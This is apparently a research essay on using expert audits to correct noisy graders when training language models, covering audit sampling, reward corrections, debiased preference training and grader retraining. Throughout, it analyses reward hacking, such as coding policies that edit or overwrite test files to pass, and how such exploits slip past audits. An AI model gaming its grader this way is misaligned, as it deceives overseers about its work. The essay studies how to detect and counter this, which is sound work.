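The saving depends on how much the grader's reliability varies between outputs, and a calibrated judge's reliability may not vary much. For the LLM judge that marked the coding attempts out of 10, the best rule audits attempts marked 8 (gold rate 70%) about 1.7 times as often as those marked 9 (gold rate 92.5%), but saves only about 5% of the audits.

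Poor uncertainty scores can make active sampling worse than random sampling. When Zrnic and Candès trained their predictor on only ten examples, active sampling did worse than random sampling until they began updating the predictor with the new labels. In Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, active sampling also did worse when the predictor of survey answers was badly trained. On text-labelling tasks, choosing audits by GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave wide confidence intervals, because the model was overconfident and some of its wrong labels were very unlikely to be audited.

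To fix this, Li and colleagues mix active and random sampling. The developer estimates the grader's errors on a first batch of audits, then picks the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. To guard against bad estimates, the method assumes they are wrong in the worst plausible way and picks the mixture that does best in that case. If the first batch is poor, the chosen mixture is close to random sampling. Li and colleagues prove that, given a good enough estimate of the right mixture, their method does no worse in large samples than active or random sampling alone, and it almost never did worse in their experiments. The developer still has to decide how wrong the estimates might be, and a bad choice can lead to too much active or too much random sampling.

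Uncertainty scores may add little even when nothing goes wrong. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the election-survey experiment in its sequential form, where the predictor learns from each new batch of labels. Ignoring the uncertainty scores gave slightly narrower intervals than the usual half-and-half mixture. On three real datasets and a synthetic one, a rule that settled on a constant rate gave intervals about as narrow as the mixture's. Both did better than random sampling with a predictor that was never updated, which suggests that much of the benefit came from updating the predictor.

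The proof covers only rules that set the chance of labeling an item without using information about that item, though they may use everything learned from earlier ones. The best such rule labels at a constant rate, set as high as the budget allows. This is unsurprising, because a rule that can't distinguish between items can only choose how many labels to buy. Uncertainty scores depend on the current output, so the proof doesn't cover them, and the evidence against them comes only from the four datasets.

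### Confident mistakes

A grader's uncertainty is a particularly poor guide to its systematic errors, because it is often confident when it makes them. A test suite gives no measure of uncertainty, and an incorrect program that exploits a gap in the tests gets the same pass as a correct one. Training makes this worse, since it tends to concentrate mistakes where the grader is most confident.

Adding a second grader and auditing disagreements helps less than one would hope, because the two graders often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict. The classifiers' confidence was useful for ranking their errors on most of the datasets with graded scales. But on one classifier's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the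 mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated the errors.

Adding judges gives less information than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, those ten are equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. Agreement still gives some information about risk, however. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the proposed risk score separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than the alternatives on all five benchmarks,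 even on comparisons where at least 80% of judges chose the same answer.

Weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the grader is confidently wrong, provided there is a floor on the audit probabilities. But the developer may never see the grader's error. Suppose 1% of the outputs contain an exploit, a trick for getting a high score without doing the task, and the grader rates them all as good with high confidence. The half-and-half mixture audits these outputs at half the random rate. The chance that 200 audits include none of them is then 37%, compared with 13% for purely random audits.

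### What 200 audits miss

If an exploit appears in a share $q$ of outputs, the chance that $n$ random audits all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. For 200 audits, this is 13% when $q$ is 1% and 82% when $q$ is 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the developer would need about 300 audits for the more common exploit and about 3,000 for the rarer one. If the developer finds no cases of an exploit in 200 audits, they can be 95% confident only that it appears in less than about 1.5% of outputs. These figures assume the expert always recognises the exploit in an audited output.

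Auditing more of the high-scoring outputs improves the odds of catching an exploit, because an exploit has to score well to earn a high reward. With a pass/fail test suite, this doesn't narrow the search much, because 70% of attempts pass. A finer score, such as an LLM judge's mark, helps much more. The table assumes that every exploit passes the tests and also lands in the top tenth of outputs on a finer score.

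| How the developer spends 200 audits | Chance of missing an exploit in 1% of outputs | Chance of missing an exploit in 0.1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **All random** | 13% | 82% |
| **Half random, half by uncertainty (grader sure of the exploits)** | 37% | 90% |
| **All on passes** | 6% | 75% |
| **140 random, 60 on the top tenth** | Under 0.1% | 48% |

Auditing only the passes would give failed attempts no chance of selection, which rules out an unbiased estimate of the success rate. If no exploits are in the top tenth, the 60 extra audits will find none.

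Another option is to sort outputs into strata by task type or difficulty and fix the number of audits in each. Suppose an exploit works only on database tasks, which make up 2% of the total, and the policy uses it on half of them. The exploit then appears in 1% of all outputs, and 200 random audits include only about four database tasks. Reserving ten audits for these tasks cuts the chance of missing the exploit from 13% to about 0.1%. Sorting by difficulty makes sense because a policy that can't solve a task honestly has the most to gain from cheating. This may be why auditing the problems with the fewest passes worked well in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. But strata help only if the exploit is concentrated in some of them.

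Labeling the same number of outputs in every stratum can make the overall estimate much less accurate. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence, and simulated estimating its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 points when each stratum got the same number of labels and 2.46 when the numbers were proportional to the strata's sizes. The best possible allocation, which also gives more labels to strata where answers vary more, had an error of 2.41. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. These estimates stay valid even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated, because it is used only to sort the answers into strata, and the answers to label are chosen at random within each stratum.

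A developer can also move audits towards the noisier strata as results come in. *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (2025) proposes a method for this, with a setting that uses plain stratified sampling instead, which is safer when there are few labels.

The random floor is still necessary alongside these methods. It finds fewer exploits per audit, but it is the only part of the plan that doesn't depend on guessing where exploits will be.

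### Separate budgets for measuring and for finding exploits

An exploit in 0.1% of outputs changes the policy's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the margin of error from 200 audits. Missing it is harmless when measuring the current policy but could be serious in training, because the optimiser may make the exploit common before the next round of audits. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they are like.

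Audits chosen to find exploits don't reliably measure how common those exploits are. If 20 of 60 hand-picked attempts turn out to be cheats, the developer knows that the exploit exists but not how often it occurs across all attempts.

A reasonable split of the 200 audits in the coding example would be 140 random ones for measuring and 60 for finding exploits. If only the 140 count towards the estimate, the standard error at the best weight rises from 2.8 points to about 3.4. The right split depends on the stage of the work. A developer comparing two finished models might use nearly all the audits for measuring, while one about to start a long training run on a new grader has more reason to look for exploits.

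The developer can avoid some of this loss by drawing the 60 extra audits at random from the top 1,000 outputs. Each of these outputs has a 6% chance of being audited in that draw and a 1.4% chance in the general one, or about 7.3% overall. The developer can then use all 200 audits, dividing errors in the top 1,000 by 0.073 and the others by 0.014. For the plain weighted estimate, this is never noisier than using the 140 alone, because no output is less likely to be audited than before.

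Experts might also follow a hunch and audit tasks that the policy suddenly began to solve, or outputs that resemble a known cheat. These audits are useful, but they have to stay out of the average. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies a related idea to prompts that have shown no failure after a few tries, using those early results and the similarities between prompts to decide which ones to sample more.

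After finding an exploit, the developer can write a check for it, run the check on all 10,000 outputs, and treat the flagged ones as a new stratum. If the check flags 300 outputs, auditing 20 of them at random gives an estimate of how many are real cheats. Random audits of the remaining outputs can still catch cheats that the check misses.

One can also deliberately make failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this to find failures of models that write code, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model fails. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no examples of most of the models' failure types. But the amplified samples sometimes missed kinds of failure that the original model produced. Where the amplified and original failures overlapped least, the estimates were far too low, or far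 too high if one example of a rare failure dominated the total.

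## Putting the correction into the training signal

The obvious way to give every output a corrected reward is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each score:

$$\hat r = \frac{F - (1-\text{Sp})}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

Correcting for the test suite's error rates gives a reward of 1.15 for a pass and −0.69 for a fail. These rewards average 0.60 over the 10,000 attempts, which matches the experts' rate, but they give the policy almost no new information to learn from.

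### Why a fixed correction doesn't redirect training

The corrected reward is a straight-line function of the raw one, $aF + b$, with $a = 1.85$ and $b = -0.69$. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[(aF+b)\,\nabla\log\pi] = a\,\mathbb{E}[F\,\nabla\log\pi] + b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi] = a\,\mathbb{E}[F\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

The term with $b$ vanishes for the same reason that subtracting 10 points from every score had no effect. This leaves the original gradient multiplied by 1.85. The developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients anyway. Any correction that depends only on the pass/fail verdict likewise just rescales the reward and adds a constant.

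The scale does matter if training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, because the reward then competes with the penalty. The usual penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that balances the two best is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. Suppose that on one hard task the starting policy fails 90% of the time, solves the task honestly 2% of the time and cheats its way past the tests 8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives these results:

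| Reward | Fails | Honest passes | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (starting policy)** | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| **Raw pass/fail** | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| **Rogan–Gladen corrected** | 0.1% | 20% | 80% |
| **Gold label** | 23% | 75% | 2% |

Cheats outnumber honest passes four to one under any reward that gives both the same score. The Rogan–Gladen correction strengthens the reward relative to the penalty, which turns the last few failures into passes, most of them cheats.

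A correction can do slightly more when the score is finer. The isotonic map fitted earlier to the LLM judge's marks isn't a straight line, so it changes the gradient. The corrected reward rises 50 points from a mark of 7 to a mark of 8, and only 10 points from 4 to 7. But the map keeps the judge's order, so a cheating solution marked 9 still gets a higher reward than an honest one marked 8.

### Noise correction on language models

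In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models learning mathematics and programming. In GRPO, a common training method, the policy answers each prompt several times. GRPO subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A variant, Dr.GRPO, skips the division.

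The analysis assumes that the grader passes a wrong answer with one fixed probability and fails a right answer with another, regardless of what else the answer contains. As before, $d$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that under Dr.GRPO the gradient from the noisy rewards is exactly $d$ times the gradient from perfect ones, so this kind of noise shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Under ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any linear correction. Their version for GRPO therefore also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under perfect rewards.

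The correction can still help, because the weight on the KL penalty is fixed. When the reward signal shrinks by a factor of $d$, it counts for less relative to the penalty, and training settles on a worse policy. Dividing the reward by $d$ restores their original balance. Equivalently, a developer could multiply the penalty's weight by $d$ and raise the learning rate to match.

The experiments used small models, mostly on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. When the researchers randomly passed 20% of wrong answers and failed 30% of right ones, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 65.9% accuracy without the correction and 70.6% with it, compared with 74.3% with perfect rewards. With real reward models as graders, Dr.GRPO gained between 2.3 and 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that passed 53% of bad programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

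Some of these gains may be due to chance. Under ordinary GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation is mathematically equivalent to not correcting them, so it should leave training unchanged. With one reward model, however, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. This drop looks more like variation between runs, perhaps combined with numerical differences, though El Mansouri and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the correction needs both parts. The drop is larger than several of the reported gains.

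How they measured the error rates also limits what the correction can catch. They set aside a fifth of the training problems and created the wrong answers themselves, by changing numbers or inserting bugs. The resulting false-pass rate applies to these planted mistakes, and a policy that finds its own way to exploit the grader may get wrong answers past it far more often.

### When error rates differ between tasks

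The theory in *Noise-corrected GRPO* allows each prompt its own error rates, although the experiments used a single pair for all of them. Differences in these rates between prompts can change the direction of training. If $d$ is 0.8 for web tasks and 0.2 for database tasks, the web gradient keeps 80% of its strength and the database gradient keeps 20%, so training favours web tasks four to one. A single correction multiplies both gradients by the same number and leaves the imbalance in place. Separate corrections multiply the web gradient by 1.25 and the database gradient by 5, which removes it.

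The difference is even greater if the tests for database tasks pass bad code more often than good code, so that $d$ is −0.2. Raw rewards would then train the policy to write worse database code, and a separate correction would reverse that effect.

Estimating separate rates for each kind of task takes many more audits. If the developer spreads 200 audits over 20 kinds of task, each kind gets ten, perhaps six good attempts and four bad ones. The standard error of $d$ is then about 0.27, half the test suite's overall $d$ of 0.54. For some kinds of task, the estimate could easily have the wrong sign, and the correction would then train the policy to fail at them.

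Even knowing the exact error rates for every task would not fix the hard task above. All passes on that task would still earn one reward and all fails another, so cheats would earn the same reward as honest passes and still outnumber them four to one.

### Biases that differ between outputs

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, worked out what reward errors do to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Their subject is agents that practise inside a learned simulation and get their rewards from a learned model, but the result applies more widely. Random errors that average zero leave the gradient correct on average and only make it noisier, and the noise shrinks as the agent collects more attempts. Now suppose that the reward for output $y$ is too high by $b(y)$. Leaving out the time steps, the expected gradient becomes

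$$\nabla J + \nabla B, \qquad B = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,b(y)\,],$$

where $J$ is the true average reward and $B$ is the grader's average bias on the current policy. With $K$ attempts, the expected squared error of the gradient is its variance for one attempt divided by $K$, plus $\|\nabla B\|^2$. More attempts reduce only the variance.

Training therefore responds to how the bias changes as the policy changes, not to its current size. In the coding example, $B$ is only 0.10, but it changes with the kind of code the policy writes. The tests overstate the success rate by 70 points among the 1,000 suspicious-looking attempts from the previous section, and by about 3 points among the other 9,000. Moving one percentage point of attempts from ordinary to suspicious-looking raises the overall bias by about two-thirds of a point, and training on the raw reward encourages that shift.

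A reward that is wrong on only a few steps can produce a bad policy. In a check on random toy decision problems, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a bonus to three of the possible steps. In three such problems, the policy that was best for the altered reward ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of all policies by true reward. The bonuses were deliberately misleading, so the example shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

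To redirect training, a correction has to treat outputs of the same task differently. The developer could replace each raw score with the gold rate for that kind of attempt. An ordinary pass would earn 0.87, a suspicious pass 0.30 and a fail 0.17, which still averages 0.60. Tampering with the tests would then earn a much lower reward than solving the task, but a slightly higher one than failing, because 30% of the suspicious attempts are good. A policy that can't solve a task honestly would therefore have a small incentive to tamper. This approach amounts to a crude new grader, and it can only penalise what somebody has already learned to flag.

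### Correcting the gradient itself

The developer can avoid modelling the grader's mistakes by applying the difference estimator, the basic form of prediction-powered inference, to the gradient. Write $s$ for $\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$, the direction in which an output pulls the policy. The corrected gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} F_j\,s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (Y_i - F_i)\,s_i.$$

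The corrected gradient estimate has expected value $\mathbb{E}[Fs] + \mathbb{E}[(Y-F)s] = \mathbb{E}[Ys]$, which is the gradient training would follow if experts audited every output. This holds for any grader, however uneven its bias, as long as both sets of outputs are random draws from the current policy on the same tasks.

Suppose the developer audits a random 2% of a batch of 10,000 attempts. Unaudited attempts keep their raw score $F$, and an audited attempt with expert score $Y$ earns $F + 50\,(Y-F)$, because it represents 50 attempts. A bad attempt that passed the tests earns −49 if audited, and a good attempt that failed them earns 50. The batch contains about 1,500 bad passes, of which the experts catch about 30. The correction subtracts 50 points from each of those 30, or about 1,500 in all, which offsets what the bad passes wrongly earned.

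The 1,470 bad passes that nobody audited still earn full reward. The correction discourages them only to the extent that they resemble the audited ones. If most bad passes edit the test files, the 30 heavy penalties push the policy away from editing test files, which offsets the reward that the others get for it. If every bad pass used a different trick, the penalties would mostly discourage tricks that appear nowhere else in the batch. The gradient would still be right on average over many draws of the audits, but any single update could be far off.

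These updates are noisy. Suppose the size of $s$ is unrelated to the verdicts and training subtracts the average reward first, as most methods do. Then the variances from estimating the success rate also apply here. With 10,000 unaudited attempts and 200 audits, the corrected gradient has about 46 times the variance of the raw one. It has only 19% less variance than a gradient from the 200 audited attempts alone, or 33% less at the best weight $\lambda$. Even at that weight, it is only about as precise as a gradient from 300 expert verdicts.

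For a single update, the raw gradient may well be closer to the true gradient than the corrected one. The argument for the correction is that its sampling errors partly cancel over many updates if they are independent. After 100 updates, they add up to only about ten times the error of one update, while a bias that keeps pointing the same way grows a hundredfold. The errors are independent only if each update gets its own audits. Reusing the same 200 audits repeats their sampling error each time.

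Timor and colleagues give a rule for how thorough each audit should be, provided the experts' errors average zero. For a fixed budget, their bound on the extra noise is proportional to the cost of a judgment multiplied by its noise variance. If doubling the cost more than halves the variance, it is better to buy fewer, more thorough audits. Otherwise, it is better to buy more, cheaper ones. The rule doesn't cover systematic expert errors, which carry over directly into the gradient.

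### A test on simulated robots

The closest tested analogue comes from robotics. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, trained simulated robots that hop, walk or run. The robots had a little experience in an expensive target simulator and a lot in a cheap one with different gravity or friction. For each trajectory, the method computes the quantity whose gradient trains the policy, once in each simulator, and combines them as

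$$Z = X^{\text{target}} + c\,(X^{\text{cheap}} - \mu^{\text{cheap}}),$$

where $\mu^{\text{cheap}}$ is the average over the large cheap batch. This is the weighted estimator from before, with $c = -\lambda$, so the reduction in noise depends on the correlation between the two simulators' results. Liu and colleagues proved that training converges to a policy that small changes can't improve in the target simulator, however wrong the cheap one is.

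Each update used 100 samples from the target simulator and up to 100 times as many from a simulator that takes less compute to run. With 20 random seeds per setting, the method significantly beat training on the target samples alone in all eight settings where the extra data were harmless or helpful and the simulators differed only mildly or moderately. When gravity differed fivefold between the simulators, the correlation and the gain both fell to almost nothing. The gain also mostly disappeared once each update had more than about 500 target samples.

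The control variate was safer than training on cheap data alone, although rival methods that relied more on the cheap simulator sometimes did better. Training on cheap data alone collapsed in 5 of 15 settings, while the control variate collapsed in one. A method collapsed if its median final score fell below half that of training on target samples alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that noise in the estimate of $c$ caused some of the remaining instability.

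In the most extreme test, the cheap simulator's reward was the exact negative of the true one. A robot trained only on this reward learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. The control variate still clearly beat training on the target samples alone, since a reward whose sign is always flipped is as informative as the true reward. This error is the opposite of a blind spot, however, because the reward was wrong in the same way everywhere.

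Pairing cheap and expensive measurements should transfer to expert audits quite easily, because an expert and a test suite can judge the same output, whereas the researchers had to reuse the same random numbers in both simulators to keep the trajectories similar. The amount of fresh data is much harder to match. The robots trained on up to a million target samples, with 100 new ones for each update, and hardly any developer could buy that many audits. The policies were also far simpler than a language model.

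### Debiasing preference training

Many developers train on preferences instead of scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of outputs in which the better one is labelled, and trains the policy to favour that output more than the starting policy did. For one pair, let $m$ measure how much more strongly the policy favours output 1 over output 2 than the starting policy does. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the label favours output 1 and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if it favours output 2, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

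Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the difference estimator to this loss. An AI judge labels $N$ pairs. People label $n$ other pairs, and the judge labels those too. The debiased loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \ell(m_j, \hat Z_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\,\big[\ell(m_i, \hat Z_i) - \ell(m_i, Z_i)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $\hat Z$ is the judge's label and $Z$ is the human one. The weight $w_i$ is an importance weight for audited pairs that came from a different model. It is the probability of the two outputs under the model that wrote the judge's pairs, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the audited pairs. If one model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

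The bracket is zero where the judge and the human agree. Where they disagree, the logarithms cancel and leave $m$ or $-m$, so the correction is a constant pull towards the human's choice. With 10,000 judge-labelled pairs and 200 audited ones, each audited disagreement initially pulls 100 times as hard as an ordinary pair. It also keeps pulling after the policy has learned it, when an ordinary pair would have stopped. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the loss by exaggerating its preference on a few audited pairs. The theory avoids this by assuming that rewards are bounded. In practice, a developer would probably have to cap the correction or stop training early.

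Xia and colleagues proved that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right].$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and the humans disagree, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights, which is zero when the developer knows which model wrote each pair. Audits enter only through $\nu/n$, so a judge that disagrees with humans on 5% of pairs needs a quarter as many audits as one that disagrees on 20%.

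The formula shows how the shortfall scales but doesn't give its size. Taken literally, it would make 200 audits with a disagreement rate of 20% equivalent to 1,000 human labels, but the variance calculation for the coding example gave 247. $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the starting policy's probability of any output, and this probability is extremely small for a long text. The proof also assumes that the chance of disagreement is around $\nu$ on practically every pair, so a kind of output that the judge always gets wrong could appear in very few pairs.

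### Results with random and real errors

To test the debiased loss, Xia and colleagues took preference data, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, and restored the true label on 20% of the pairs. They compared three policies: one trained with ordinary DPO on the mixture, one with the debiased loss, and one entirely on true labels. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate test on dialogue, they used a weak model as the judge and a stronger one in place of humans, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs.

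The table shows how often each policy's output beat a comparison text. For film reviews, the comparison text was the starting model's output, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive of the two. For the other tasks, it was a reference answer, and a language model chose the winner. The figures for those tasks come from nearly deterministic sampling.

| Task | Mixed labels | Debiased | All true labels | Share of the gap closed |
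|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive film reviews** | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| **Summaries** | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| **Dialogue** | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| **Dialogue, real weak judge** | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

With more random sampling, the debiased policy even slightly outperformed the one trained on true labels, for both summaries and dialogue.

The random flips make this an easy test, because they create no systematic error for the model to exploit. If people prefer one output to another 90% of the time, flipping 40% of the labels reduces that to 58%, so the better output is still preferred in most labels. With enough of these noisy labels, ordinary DPO would learn the right order for every pair. The flips weaken the signal just as the noise in El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis does, and a developer who knew the flip rate could correct for it without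 looking at any outputs.

The weak judge in the table's last row is more realistic than random flips, since its mistakes presumably depend on what the outputs contain. It disagreed with the stronger model about as often as the random flips disagreed with the true labels, but the correction closed only 60% of the gap, compared with 92% for the random flips. The two dialogue tests also used different pairs and evaluators, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference. In both tests, the pairs were fixed before training began, so the policy could not generate new outputs and learn to produce more of what the judge overrates.

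Xia and colleagues' other method does let the policy produce new outputs. It builds on *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which directly maximises the probability that a person would prefer the policy's output to the starting policy's. At each step the judge compares fresh outputs, and the method subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias from the result:

$$\widehat{\text{Bias}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat Z_i - Z_i)\,\frac{\pi(Y_i^{(1)})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_i^{(2)})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(Y_i^{(1)})\,\pi_{\text{gen}}(Y_i^{(2)})},$$

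averaged over both orders of the pair, where $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that wrote the audited pairs. The estimate depends on the current policy $\pi$. If training makes an output that the judge overrated more likely, its weight rises, the estimated bias rises with it and the objective falls. This is the $\nabla B$ term from above, estimated from audits and subtracted. It can only act on kinds of output that the audits include, and the weights become unreliable as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{gen}}$.

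In the tests with random flips, debiased IPO closed between 12% and 46% of the gap between IPO trained on mixed labels and IPO trained on true labels, much less than debiased DPO did. On film reviews, it won 87.4% of comparisons, against 79.9% with mixed labels and 96.4% with true labels. On summaries it won 71.7%, against 66.2% and 85.3%, and an uncorrected version of IPO that trains on fixed pairs did slightly better, at 73.1%. Adding a term computed from the human labels alone raised the debiased result to 77.6%. With real models as judge and stand-in human, which agreed on 78% of pairs, debiased IPO gained only about two points over plain IPO. Training lasted only one epoch, so longer runs might have given different results.

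### When cheap data reduce the need for expert data

All of these methods treat the cheap labels as a biased version of the expert ones and subtract the bias. Another approach lets the policy learn the structure of the task from cheap labels and uses the expert labels only to adjust what the policy does with that structure. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which this provably reduces the number of expert labels needed.

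Their example compares a student doctor with an experienced one. Two patients describe a recurring morning headache in different words. The student recognises that both have the same complaint, blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor also groups them together, but orders a blood test because a headache after lying down can be serious. The student prescribes the wrong treatment but groups the patients correctly, and learning to group patients takes most of the data.

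Zhu and colleagues turn this into requirements on two policies, one trained to satisfy the cheap grader and one trained to satisfy the expert. Strictly, each "response" below is a distribution over responses. If either policy responds identically to two prompts, the other policy must too. Prompts that get similar responses from the cheap policy must get fairly similar ones from the expert policy. Every response the expert policy gives must be one the cheap policy gives to some prompt, even if it is the wrong prompt. Finally, a small number $D$ of coordinates must be enough to describe all the responses.

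If this holds, the expert policy is the cheap policy with a small *adapter* in the middle, a function that maps each group of prompts to the right response. The developer first trains a whole model on plentiful cheap preferences using DPO, then freezes it and trains only the adapter on expert preferences. In the worst-case bounds, the number of expert labels grows exponentially with $D$, or, without cheap data, with $D'$, the much larger number of coordinates needed to describe the prompts. The comparison assumes that the first stage has learned its part perfectly, and the 2024 preprint contains no experiments.

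The conditions are plausible for a student doctor. Zhu and colleagues don't expect them to hold for crowdworkers with no medical background, who may not recognize which patients belong together. The conditions also look implausible for a grader with a serious exploit. If the coding policy learns that overwriting the test file passes every task, it gives much the same response to tasks that need quite different solutions, so no adapter could recover which solution belongs to which task. The policy may also have stopped producing honest solutions altogether, in which case the developer would need the expert labels to teach them from scratch.

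## Retraining the cheap grader on audited outputs

With the corrected gradient, experts caught about 30 of the 1,500 bad attempts that had passed the tests, and the other 1,470 still earned full reward. Retraining the grader is a way to catch the rest. The developer trains the policy against the cheap grader until the gold score stops rising. Experts then audit the policy's new outputs, the developer updates the grader on their verdicts, and training continues against the new version. Reward models and LLM judges can learn from the audits directly, but with a test suite the developer would have to write new tests or add a judge that reads the code and can overrule the tests.

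Suppose the developer adds such a judge. Of the 10,000 coding attempts, 1,000 look suspicious because the agent edited a test file, and 700 of those are bad. A random sample of 200 audits would include about 14 of the 700. From those 14, the judge might learn to fail every attempt that edits a test file, which would remove the reward from all 700. It would also fail the 300 suspicious attempts that were good, perhaps because the task called for new tests. The pass rate would drop from 70% to the true success rate of 60%, but the grader would still misjudge 1,600 attempts, down from 2,000.

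The difference estimator and the corrected gradient are unbiased however bad the grader is, because they use audits only to measure its errors. A retrained grader extrapolates from the audited outputs to the rest, and may do so incorrectly. The developer can combine retraining with either correction by using a separate set of audits to measure the retrained grader's errors.

### Learning from written critiques

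*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested the loop on two tasks that have no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Stronger models stood in for the experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 grading the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 grading the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it out of 100. The cheap grader was the same small model as the policy.

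The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - S_0}{S_{\max} - S_0},$$

where $S$ is the expert's average score for the trained policy, $S_0$ is the score before training, and $S_{\max}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's scores for every output. Direct training raised the score by 39 points on stories and 18 on plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points and 6 points. $S_{\max}$ isn't a hard ceiling, since the researchers chose by hand when to stop direct training, before the outputs lost too much of their variety.

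| Grader | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Never updated** | 8% | 39% |
| **Updated with rubrics** | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| **Fine-tuned on critiques, smaller budgets** | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| **Fine-tuned on critiques, largest budget** | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Even the result in the first row depended on some audits. The expert scored the policy every 50 to 100 training steps, and the researchers reported the last checkpoint before the score fell. A developer who couldn't tell when to stop would probably do worse.

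For the rubric updates, the expert model read ten outputs along with its own grading and the cheap grader's, then wrote a scoring guide for the grader to follow. Ye and Benton generated 20 guides this way for stories and 10 for plans, and averaged the grades from the best three. To compare guides they used the *advantage* of each output, which is its score minus the average score for the policy's other outputs on the same prompt. If training raises the probability of each output in proportion to its advantage under the grader, then a small step changes the expert's average score by about

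$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{grader}}],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $R_{\text{expert}}$ the expert's score and $A_{\text{grader}}$ the advantage under the cheap grader. A guide that makes the two graders' advantages correlate more strongly should therefore train a better policy. Among guides written in the same way, it generally did.

Measuring this correlation cleanly takes around 1,000 expert samples, so most of the budget went to choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, and only a small part went to writing them. The formula was also too optimistic, usually predicting an improvement even when the expert's score was falling. This may be because the policy can suddenly start to write incoherent or extremely long stories, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture.

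Nearly all of the gain from rubrics came with the first update. On plans, rubrics did no better than the unaudited grader. The stronger model already graded fairly well from a plain prompt, so explicit instructions may have helped it less.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's whole grading, from the critique to the score, and received fresh examples from the current policy every few hundred steps. It needed thousands of examples before the first round of training, because fine-tuning on only a few made it agree with the expert less than before.

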